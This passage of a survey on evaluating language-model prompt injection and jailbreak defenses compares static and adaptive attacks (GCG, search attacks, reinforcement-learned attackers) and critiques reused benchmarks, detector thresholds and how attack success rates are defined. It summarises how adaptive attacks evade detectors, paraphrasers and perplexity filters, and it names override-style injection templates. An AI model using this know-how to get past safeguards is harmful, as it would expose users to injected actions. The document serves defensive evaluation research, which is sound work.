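A first evaluation can overstate a defense's robustness because it used too few kinds of attack or because the attacks weren't adapted to the defense. Jia and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for distinguishing these two problems. They re-evaluated StruQ and SecAlign, a predecessor of Meta SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 8B that the developers had released. In the original tests, which relied mainly on one injected instruction, handwritten attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time, and GCG succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign.

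Jia and colleagues first varied the tasks while keeping the same types of attack. One of their two benchmarks, OpenPromptInjection, pairs seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, so that each can be the user's task or the attacker's. The other, MMLU-PI, uses multiple-choice exam questions. They then adapted the attacks to the defenses. Both defenses mark the boundary between instructions and data with special tokens and delete those tokens from untrusted text, so the adapted attacks used ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way as the special ones.

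The table shows the model's average score, from 0 to 1, on the attacker's task. The first number in each cell is for OpenPromptInjection and the second for MMLU-PI.

| Attack | StruQ | SecAlign | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, existing | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| Handwritten, adapted | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.24 |
| GCG, existing | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
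| GCG, adapted | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

For StruQ, most of the increase in attack success came before any adaptation. GCG's success rate rose from 4% in the original evaluation to 80% and 88% with varied tasks, and adapting the attack added only another 12 to 20 percentage points. For SecAlign on OpenPromptInjection, varying the tasks and adapting the attack raised the success rate by about the same amount.

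These figures are rough because Jia and colleagues ran GCG on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other to save computing time. Their GCG runs may also have differed from the original ones in ways other than the choice of tasks. Adapting the handwritten attack made it weaker against SecAlign, perhaps because the adapted text was about twice as long and harder for the model to process.

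The existing handwritten attack defeated Instruction Hierarchy without any adaptation. Instruction Hierarchy is an OpenAI training method, deployed in GPT-4o mini, that teaches a model to give the developer's instructions priority over text from tools and web pages. The attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. GPT-4o mini scores 0.71 and 0.73 when a user asks it to do the benchmarks' tasks directly, so it seems to have done the attacker's tasks about as well as it would have done a user's.

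StruQ and SecAlign also made the model less useful. Their developers had found similar win rates when they compared the defended and undefended models with an older model. Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models directly with the undefended Llama 3 8B. A judge model preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4% of the time, where equally good models would score about 50%. On OpenPromptInjection, the average task score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 for StruQ and 0.48 for SecAlign. On MMLU-PI, it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for StruQ and 0.34 for SecAlign.

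This loss also makes the defenses look more secure than they are, because a model that follows the attacker's instructions but gets the answer wrong counts as having resisted. SecAlign's attack success score of 0.14 under the handwritten attack on MMLU-PI is less reassuring given that the model scores only 0.34 when answering the user.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives another example of a narrow test. On 2,002 AgentDojo cases, Meta SecAlign's 70B model reduced the success rate of ordinary planted instructions from 18.7% to 0.0%. The paper then found, without optimizing the attack, that 11.8% of planted instructions succeeded when they were written to lie dormant until the user sent a later, harmless message. By then the instruction was part of the conversation history, a situation that Meta SecAlign's training had not covered.

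*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) provides cleaner evidence about adaptation. The researchers tested eight defenses, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing and further training, on agents built from two small models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool use. Their attacks had white-box access to the agent and the defense, and succeeded more than half the time against every combination of agent and defense they tested. Without any defense, the benchmark's original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent.

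For two of the defenses, they also ran a control by optimizing the attack text as if there were no defense:

- A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as the gibberish that GCG tends to produce. Attacks that ignored the filter succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. Attacks designed to produce more natural text succeeded 76% and 61% of the time.
- A paraphraser rewrites incoming text to break up carefully chosen strings. Attacks that ignored it succeeded 53% and 8% of the time, and attacks designed to survive rewriting succeeded 79% and 54% of the time.

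Both sides of the comparison used optimized text, so the extra 26 to 52 percentage points come from designing the attack around the defense. Adapting the attacks also made them harder to detect: a trained detector caught 61% of the original attacks but only 1% of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses or measure how the defenses affect ordinary use.

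### Why the gaps differ in size

Other studies have found much smaller gaps between the success rates of static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the June 2026 preprint that introduced RETA, tested seven existing defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The success rate of the strongest attack on each defense averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

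The increase varied widely between defenses. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case rate for PIGuard rose from 5.7% to 50%, while for Prompt Sandwiching it rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%. The static attacks ran on all 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran only on 40 that had already proved vulnerable. The undefended model's worst-case rate also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so part of the average increase may come from easier cases or generally better attacks rather than weaknesses in the defenses.

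These adaptive attackers also appear to have been weak. The best adaptive attack beat the undefended model in only 57.5% of the 40 cases, although at least one of six simple fixed attacks had already beaten the same model in every case. The adaptive attack used a 4-billion-parameter attacker model and at most 200 queries per case, while Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries.

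More tries raise an attacker's chance of success even if it learns nothing from them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, during which the attacker saw each reply and could change its approach. But an attacker with an independent 1% chance per try would succeed about 14% of the time in 15 tries without adapting. Measuring how much adaptation contributed would require a comparison with 15 varied attempts written in advance.

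Meta SecAlign is a good defense for comparing attackers because several teams have tested it. *Claudini* (2026) had AI agents invent new optimization algorithms and used those algorithms to make the model print a fixed word. *SecPO* (2026) attacked Meta SecAlign to compare it with a new defense. Some rows below refer to smaller models trained with the same method as Meta SecAlign.

| Study | Model | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
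|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 5%, static | 96%, search with up to 800 queries |
| *Claudini* | Llama 70B | 82%, best existing method after tuning | 100%, algorithms invented by AI agents |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Qwen3-4B | 4.5%, worst of five static attacks | 25%, worst of six adaptive attacks |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3%, worst of five static attacks | 20%, worst of six adaptive attacks |
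| *SecPO* | Llama 3.1 8B | — | 89.6%, average of three adaptive attacks |

The results in the two rows for Llama 3.1 8B differ widely. A genetic search, which builds new attacks from the best earlier ones, succeeded 20% of the time in the RETA preprint and 89.1% of the time in *SecPO*. PISmith, which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, succeeded 2.5% of the time in the RETA preprint and 95.1% of the time in *SecPO*. The test cases probably differed, and so did the budgets, but someone who had read only one of the papers would have a very different idea of how strong the defense is from someone who had read only the other.

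*Claudini* also shows that an attack with a good enough optimizer can succeed without using knowledge of how the defense works. The agents developed their algorithms on other models and for a different purpose, yet the best of these algorithms succeeded every time against Meta SecAlign.

Different attackers also find different weaknesses. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model found alone. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4, although the overall attack success rates against the two models were similar.

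*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed much more often when the user tells the agent to do whatever a document requires instead of naming an action. A defense will therefore look stronger on a benchmark with mostly precise requests than on one with vague requests.

### Objections to adaptive testing

Nasr and colleagues assume a well-resourced attacker because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. One objection is that any defense will fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they distinguish a defense that would take more computation to break than anyone has, as good encryption does, from one that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day.

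Their search attacks needed fairly few queries. Against agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46, depending on the defense. Adaptive attacks don't beat every defense, though. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) sent more than 20,000 attacks from an adaptive program against nine defense configurations meant to protect secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

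Another objection is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, while a real attacker may see only that the message was blocked. This is a fair objection for Model Armor, but it matters less for the three downloadable detectors, because an attacker can run them and get the scores.

Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with much less information. Their program isn't told which defense is in use and receives only the success rate of each planted text. A language model uses a ranking of earlier attempts to infer what kind of defense might be blocking them, then writes a new attempt. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, this raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0%. The best attack on PIGuard in the RETA preprint, which also had no access to detector scores, reached 50% on Qwen3-4B, and the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 71% on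 Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and cases differ, so the gaps between these rates don't show how much the scores helped. But in all three studies, PIGuard did far worse than its static results suggested.

Ma and colleagues criticize the earlier study for using white-box attackers and for often relying on human help, which they say makes it hard to reproduce. The reproducibility criticism is fair for the human contest that accompanied the automated attacks. But "white-box" is too broad, since only the gradient attack on RPO needed the model's gradients, while the search attacks used replies and scores.

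After seeing each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against it. That is reasonable for a security test, because real attackers also choose their attacks, but the team acknowledges that the results therefore can't be used to rank the defenses.

Picking the worst result from several small tests tends to overstate the attack success rate. With 40 cases and a true rate near 50%, chance typically moves each measured rate by about 8 points, and the highest of six is likely to be one that chance raised. This affects the RETA preprint's worst-case averages more than the search results of Nasr and colleagues, because those come from one method.

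A more serious concern is that the searches tailor each text to a known scenario and count it as a success if it works once. An attacker who hides text in a hotel review can't test it on the victim's agent and doesn't know what the victim will ask. Ma and colleagues come closer to this by scoring each text on several user requests that would lead the agent to read it. Their 28.0% for PIGuard may therefore be more relevant to such an attacker than 71%, although an attacker who can test texts on a copy of the product is in a stronger position.

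Finally, a developer might say that a defense is only meant to make attacks take more effort, which query counts can roughly measure. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successful search took a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, about 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 58 with no defense to 110 with MELON, but fell to 38 with Prompt Sandwiching. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort that the better defenses add. Even so, a few dozen extra queries will not deter an attacker who can automate them, unless the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

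Developers often intend to combine several defenses. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded against multiple detectors combined. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a better result for his own layered system. Attacks aimed at one of its detectors cut that detector's success rate from 100% to 0%, but the whole system caught all 20 of them. Because these attacks targeted only one layer, they were effectively static attacks on the others. An attacker who knew about all the layers would try to evade them all at once.

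### What successes and failures prove

A single successful attack within the stated threat model disproves a claim that such attacks can't succeed, and a high success rate for adaptive attacks disproves a claim that they rarely do. Neither result shows how often real attackers will succeed, since that depends on who attacks and what they can observe. Breaking one defense also doesn't show that no defense of its kind can work.

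Developers of newer training-based defenses have answered the criticism mainly by testing against stronger attacks. *SecPO* trains the model on attacks found by an automated search instead of on a fixed collection. On Llama 3.1 8B, three kinds of adaptive attack not used in training succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 89.6% for Meta SecAlign, and the model's performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. This improvement fits the observation by Nasr and colleagues that in research on images, only training against freshly optimized attacks produced real robustness. *SecOPD* (2026), which introduces another training method, reports a tenfold reduction in the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack and explicitly disputes the view that one can't rely on a model to be secure.

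These tests are much better than those the older defenses passed, and the improvement over Meta SecAlign is large enough that it is probably real. However, the tests come from the developers of the defenses, and an attack success rate of 10.5% would be dangerous in an assistant that can send money. Stronger attacks may raise that rate, as they did for Meta SecAlign.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the defense may be strong or the attack may be weak. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent can make. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. Their handwritten adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Because an attacker could always use the standard attack instead, the lower rate shows only that the adaptive attack was weaker. They call the contrast with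 defenses that fail under adaptive attack "suggestive, not conclusive". Progent also resisted Ma and colleagues' program on GPT-4o mini, which strengthens the case for Progent because the two attacks were so different.

Even a very large number of failed attacks doesn't show that a different kind of attack would fail. If the 15,000 failed attacks on the output filter were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, the true success rate would almost certainly be below 0.03%. But they all came from one program, and a person or a better program might find an attack that it never tried.

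*RAISED* (2026), which introduces a training-based defense against prompt injection, is a good example of how to report a failed attack. Its evaluation included an attempt to break the defense with PISmith. For most combinations of model and defense, every attempt scored zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from and never improved. The paper states that a failed run is no evidence of adaptive robustness and claims only that the defense resists static attacks, instead of presenting the result as an adaptive attack success rate of 0%.

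## Benchmark reuse and what fixed test sets can show

A fixed test set gives every defense the same requests and often the same attacks. Anyone can repeat such a test, but developers and model providers also learn its contents in advance.

### Five widely used test sets

AdvBench, from the 2023 paper that introduced GCG, is a list of 520 harmful requests in which some topics recur often. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, counted 24 requests about bombs, so a model that has learned to refuse this one topic passes almost 5% of the test. HarmBench's 400 text requests, from 2024, cover a wider range of subjects, including copyright infringement. HarmBench also includes implementations of 18 attack methods that users can run against the model they are testing.

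Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, complained that many older sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfill. Of the 100 harmful requests in their own set, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 are new. Good results on JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmBench are therefore less independent than they look. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps catch defenses that refuse anything containing a suspicious word. JailbreakBench includes an archive of attack prompts from GCG, PAIR, a random search and a website of handwritten jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues treat results from replaying these prompts as only a lower bound.

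Researchers often test prompt injection defenses on the seven language tasks in OpenPromptInjection, using five handwritten attacks. According to Jia and colleagues, the attacks differ in what comes between the user's data and the attacker's instruction: nothing, characters such as line breaks, an order to ignore earlier instructions, a false statement that the task is complete, or the last three combined.

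*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. This gives 629 test cases, and a later version has 949. The cases are less varied than these totals suggest. Each of the nine banking goals, for example, is paired with 16 user tasks, so a defense that recognizes one of those goals can pass 16 cases. Ordinary code checks whether the attacker succeeded, for example whether money left the account, so there is no judge model to fool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that the benchmark can give the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user, to test whether the agent can do it at all.

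AgentDojo's best-known built-in attack is a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues expected others to add stronger attacks, and wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks". Researchers can add an attack by writing a single function that turns an attacker's goal into text to inject.

Nobody seems to have counted how many defense papers run only a benchmark's built-in attacks. The earlier table of first evaluations lists AgentDojo for four defenses, and only RETA was clearly tested against planted attacks adapted to that defense. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize static testing and list AgentDojo as a static benchmark in *PIArena*, but they ran only its default attack when they tested eight defenses on it.

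*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) shows how easy the built-in attack has become to stop. The paper's Sanitizer asks a language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool result. On GPT-4o, it cut the attack's success rate from 58% to 0%, but stronger attacks by the same researchers succeeded 30% of the time on the Slack tasks.

### How reuse inflates results

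Attacks go out of date as providers train models to resist them. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, a popular handwritten jailbreak, on 160 forbidden questions. It succeeded 99% of the time against Vicuna and 0% of the time against Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when asked directly, so the jailbreak made it less likely to answer, presumably because it had learned to recognize the wording. Any defense added to Llama 3 would get a perfect score against AIM. Newer models aren't always more resistant, though. AIM succeeded every time against DeepSeek-V3, the latest model in the study.

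The same thing happens with prompt injections. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran InjecAgent's attacks on GPT-4o without any defense and found success rates of 8.3% for the basic version and 3.8% for the enhanced version, which is meant to be stronger. Rates this low leave very little for a defense to improve.

Defenses also learn the attacks that benchmarks use. A developer typically trains a detector on known attacks and tests it on a set whose attacks follow the same few templates. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* attributes the failure of training-based defenses on rewritten attacks to such narrow training data.

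Geng and colleagues provide a neat test of this, although they don't present it as one. They compared the combined handwritten attack with a plain one that just states the attacker's task. Without a defense, the combined attack was stronger, succeeding 72% of the time against 56% for the plain attack. With a detector in place, the order reversed:

| Detector | Combined attack | Plain attack |
|---|---|---|
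| Data Sentinel | 12% | 26% |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 30% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 27% |

Nobody had optimized the plain attack against these detectors, so it probably did better because it lacks the stock phrases that let them recognize the combined attack. Chu and colleagues found something similar for jailbreaks. The strongest attack in their study, LAA, builds on a fixed template, and PromptGuard cut its success rate to 0%. PAIR and TAP, which write more varied prompts, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight of the study's defenses switched on.

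A third problem is the data leakage that Evertz and colleagues looked for, often called contamination. It is hard to prove, even when results suggest it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that Protect AI's detector had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on the requests in JailbreakBench, and takes this as evidence of memorization. But JailbreakBench's requests are plain harmful requests with no injection or disguise. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), the same detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests, so it may not be built to flag them, which could explain the drop to zero without any memorization.

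Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested for contamination by running their defense, the Sanitizer, on models whose training data, by their account, ended before AgentDojo came out in June 2024. Attack success stayed close to 0%, so memorized test cases can't explain the result, though the models may well have seen similar attacks elsewhere.

Developers can also overfit a test set without training on it, by trying several designs and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose someone tests 20 versions of a defense on 100 requests, and the true attack success rate is 10% for every version. If the results vary independently, the best version will typically show a rate of about 5%. Results on the same requests are correlated, so the real effect would be smaller, but the reported rate would still be too low.

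A detector's measured performance can depend on which prompt and threshold the evaluator chooses. Fomin tested Llama 3.1 8B as a detector with four different prompts, and the share of planted instructions it caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless inputs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that PromptArmor, another defense that uses a language model to find and remove injections, uses different instructions for different benchmarks. *GuardNet* ranks detectors by their best F1 score over all possible thresholds, which means using the test labels to choose each detector's threshold. A company that deploys a detector has to choose the threshold before the attacks arrive.

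### Testing on datasets left out of training

Fomin measured how much a detector's score depends on being trained on other examples from the same dataset. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and collections of planted instructions, ordinary questions and Enron emails. He then trained a simple classifier to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones using the internal activations they produced in a language model.

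The usual test, cross-validation, mixes all the datasets, trains on four fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. He measured both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Model whose activations the classifier used | Cross-validation AUC | AUC with each dataset left out |
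|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the share of pairs that the classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. A conventional held-out test set didn't reveal the problem. The classifier's AUC on that set was 0.997 because the prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

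Results varied a lot between datasets. The Llama classifier caught 91% of AdvBench's requests when AdvBench was left out of training, but only 43% of HarmBench's when HarmBench was left out. The Llama classifier also caught 99% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A good cross-validation score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will do on any particular new source of text.

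Fomin suspects that the classifiers partly learn to recognize datasets instead of attacks. Six of his datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also identifies the correct label. A second classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, or 97% with a different way of representing them. But this is not the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by 12.5 percentage points when he looked only at datasets containing both kinds of prompt and excluded one that was almost entirely malicious. Removing 14 features he had identified as shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

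Some of the gap may also arise because the left-out AUC pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two of the datasets), and a score of 0.6 from one needn't mean the same as 0.6 from another. The large drops in accuracy on single datasets don't have this problem, so the effect is real even if its exact size is uncertain. Fomin also stresses that leaving out a dataset tests the detector only on unfamiliar text, not against an attacker who is trying to evade it.

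In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten request-screening models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The best performer overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right 91.0% of the time on the public prompts and 33.8% of the time on the new ones. For IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, the gap between the two sets was only 6.5 percentage points.

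Young suggests contamination as a cause, but the two groups of prompts differ in other ways. The public group includes 500 ordinary conversations, which a permissive model gets right by doing nothing, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. Many of the new prompts are also framed as business or research requests, which may be harder to recognize whether or not anyone has published them. Isolating contamination would require new prompts written in the style of the old ones. The result is still a good reason not to rely on the 91%.

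Other evaluators have begun to build such differences into their tests. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) keeps one threshold for all datasets and describes an earlier evaluation that also removed duplicates across datasets. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) has 2,000 medical, legal, financial and coding prompts, half of them attacks. It separately tests changes in format, such as wrapping prompts in the kind of data structure that tools return. These changes mainly caused false alarms on harmless text. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks for the four fields from one fixed prompt, so they may share a recognizable style.

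### Common protocols and rankings of defenses

In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a platform called PromptSecurity to try to make attack success rates comparable. They describe every result by five components: the model, the attack, the defense, the sample of requests and the judge. Two results are directly comparable only if all the components and their settings match, except the one under study. The paper first appeared in October, and the revised version covers 272 studies.

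The team ran 20 jailbreak attacks and nine defenses on 11 models. Because some methods need access to a model's internals, only 1,662 combinations were workable, including runs without an attack or a defense. Each used the same 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AIR-Bench. The team chose half of the requests to challenge the defenses, because models often answered them when asked directly, and the other half to challenge the attacks, because models usually refused them.

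Even under these controlled conditions, no stable ranking emerged. On the six models that the team could only query, attacks that disguise the prompt, for example as code, looked 2.3 points stronger than the others, but excluding one method, CodeChameleon, made them look 1.7 points weaker. ABJAttack uses a helper model to write its prompts, and changing only the helper raised its success rate against Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%.

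The defenses ranked differently on different models. On the query-only models, rewriting the prompt reduced attack success by 22.0 points, compared with 16.8 for a simple input filter. On the five open models, which also faced four extra attacks, the filter did better, reducing attack success by 30.5 points compared with 27.7 for rewriting. Both defenses made the models much worse at ordinary tasks.

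The choice of attacks mattered even more for RPO. RPO cut the success rates of two attacks by 36.2 points each but raised those of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. Averaged over all the attacks, the share of harmful answers rose from 37.9% to 41.2%, although a second judge's ratings showed no clear change. Researchers could therefore accurately report that RPO helps a lot or that it does harm, depending on which of these six attacks they tested.

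PromptSecurity is a limited test of published defenses. Its input and output filters are deliberately crude, relying partly on lists of forbidden words, and its "perplexity filter" checks the model's answers, while the published defense of that name checks the prompts. Attacks that search for a prompt can see the defended model's replies, but none was designed to beat a particular defense. The team also released JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. It is useful training data, but a detector trained on it will probably have been trained on many of the public test sets.

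PIArena serves a similar purpose for prompt injection, and also generates new attacks. For each test item, a language model writes an attacker's task that fits the document, such as adding a phishing link or claiming that the user's subscription has expired. An attacker model then disguises the task using ten strategies. If the defense blocks every version, the attacker model makes the text subtler, and if the target model ignores the text, the attacker model makes it more forceful.

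Geng and colleagues ran the same defenses on PIArena's own tasks and on older benchmarks. In the table, PISanitizer, DataFilter and PromptArmor try to remove planted instructions, SecAlign++ is a model with further training, and the last four are detectors. WASP tests agents on web pages. All figures are attack success rates, and the PIArena columns are averages over 13 datasets.

| Defense | OpenPromptInjection | AgentDojo | WASP | PIArena, plain attack | PIArena, generated attacks |
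|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 42% | 37% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 7% | 38% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 0% | 6% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 8% | 27% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 6% | 37% | 50% | 92% |
| Data Sentinel | 0% | 32% | 25% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 22% | 2% | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 15% | 0% | 27% | 79% |

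All four detectors look perfect on OpenPromptInjection, so it can't be used to rank them. AgentDojo and WASP do show differences, but their rankings don't match. PISanitizer is one of the better defenses on AgentDojo but has no effect on WASP, while PromptGuard is one of the worst on AgentDojo but nearly perfect on WASP. Across the eight defenses, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks is about −0.1, so a defense's rank on one is essentially useless for predicting its rank on the other. Some of this difference may not be due to the tasks, because WASP has only 84 cases and the underlying models differ between benchmarks.

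Attention Tracker's near-zero attack success rates are misleading because it blocks so much harmless text that the model's average score on ordinary tasks falls from 74% to 15%. SecAlign++ resists the generated attacks better than any other usable defense here, but it lowers the same score to 58%.

Results from benchmarks that change or generate attacks during the test, such as PIArena, AutoDojo and *Adaptive Adversaries*, depend on the attacker model. PIArena uses a small one, Qwen3-4B, and a stronger one might produce a different ranking. Correcting a benchmark's errors can also change attack success rates as much as adding a defense does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defense fell from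 74% to 9%. They also found AgentDojo tasks in which the planted text had replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail the user's task.

### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed test sets take little compute to run. Running one attack on AgentDojo's original 629 cases takes 629 agent runs, while a search that uses up to 800 queries per case could take about 500,000. A developer can therefore rerun a fixed set after every change to a product, and a sudden rise in attack success would show that an update had broken something. Old attacks are well suited to this, since a defense that used to stop them should keep doing so.

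Fixed test sets are also useful for exposing bad defenses. If a published attack from 2023 still gets past a new filter, the filter has failed, and there is no need to consider stronger attackers. PromptArmor's 37% on WASP, the same as with no defense, is an example.

Using the same requests each time also lets researchers compare answers one by one. Hong and colleagues did this and found that RPO turned a safe answer into a harmful one in 17.7% of cases. It must have done the opposite in about 14.5%, since the overall rate of harmful answers rose by only 3.2 points. Averages from two different sets of requests could have shown the overall rise, but not the changes in individual answers.

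Comparisons between papers need more care, even when both name the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured a 58% success rate for AgentDojo's standard attack on undefended GPT-4o, while Geng and colleagues measured 42% for what appears to be the same attack and model. Different versions of the benchmark or of GPT-4o may explain the gap. Authors therefore need to test the undefended system themselves and publish the attack's success rate with and without the defense.

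A fixed set can support a claim such as "version 2 of this filter stopped 97 of JailbreakBench's 100 archived PAIR prompts on this model snapshot, compared with 60 without it, and blocked 4 of the 100 harmless requests". To claim that the filter also works on unfamiliar attacks, its developers would have to leave whole datasets or attack families out of training and choose the threshold before looking at the results. To claim anything about how it performs against attackers who respond to it, they would need to run an adaptive test.

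## What an attack success rate measures

Despite its name, an attack success rate is usually a share of goals, not of attacks. A tester takes n goals, such as 100 harmful requests, and allows up to K attempts at each. Let q_i be the i-th goal and y_it the model's reply to attempt t at that goal. A judge J looks at both and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Nguyen and colleagues, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the usual definition:

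ASR(J, K) = (number of goals i with J(q_i, y_it) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K) / n

A goal achieved after 99 failed attempts counts as much as one achieved on the first attempt. Changing K or J can therefore change the rate a lot even when the model stays the same.

Some papers count successes differently. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), a goal counts only if all K attempts succeed, so extra attempts lower the rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that the same label can have two meanings. The developers of GPTFuzzer, a jailbreak program, use "Top-1" for the success rate of the single prompt template that works on the most requests. Chu and colleagues use it for a rate in which each request can have its own successful prompt, which makes a high rate much easier to achieve. Published definitions are often ambiguous, and the code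 released with papers often leaves out the calculation.

### How successes add up over many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts, and about 98% with 392. The model is equally likely to refuse any one attempt in all three cases.

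Real attempts are rarely independent. Near-copies of one prompt tend to fail together, so they raise the chance of success less than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from failures can raise it more. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore treats a curve of success against attempts as describing one attack and one judge, not the model alone.

Goals also differ in difficulty, which an average doesn't show. Imagine 100 goals whose success probability per attempt, p, averages 1%. If p is 1% for every goal, an attacker who makes 392 attempts at each will achieve about 98 of them. If one goal always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the attacker will achieve only one, however many attempts they make. A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these two cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats p as unknown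 and uses a probability distribution to describe how it varies across goals.

### Comparing 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Huang and colleagues, who introduced Generation Exploitation, reported a success rate of 89% for it and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

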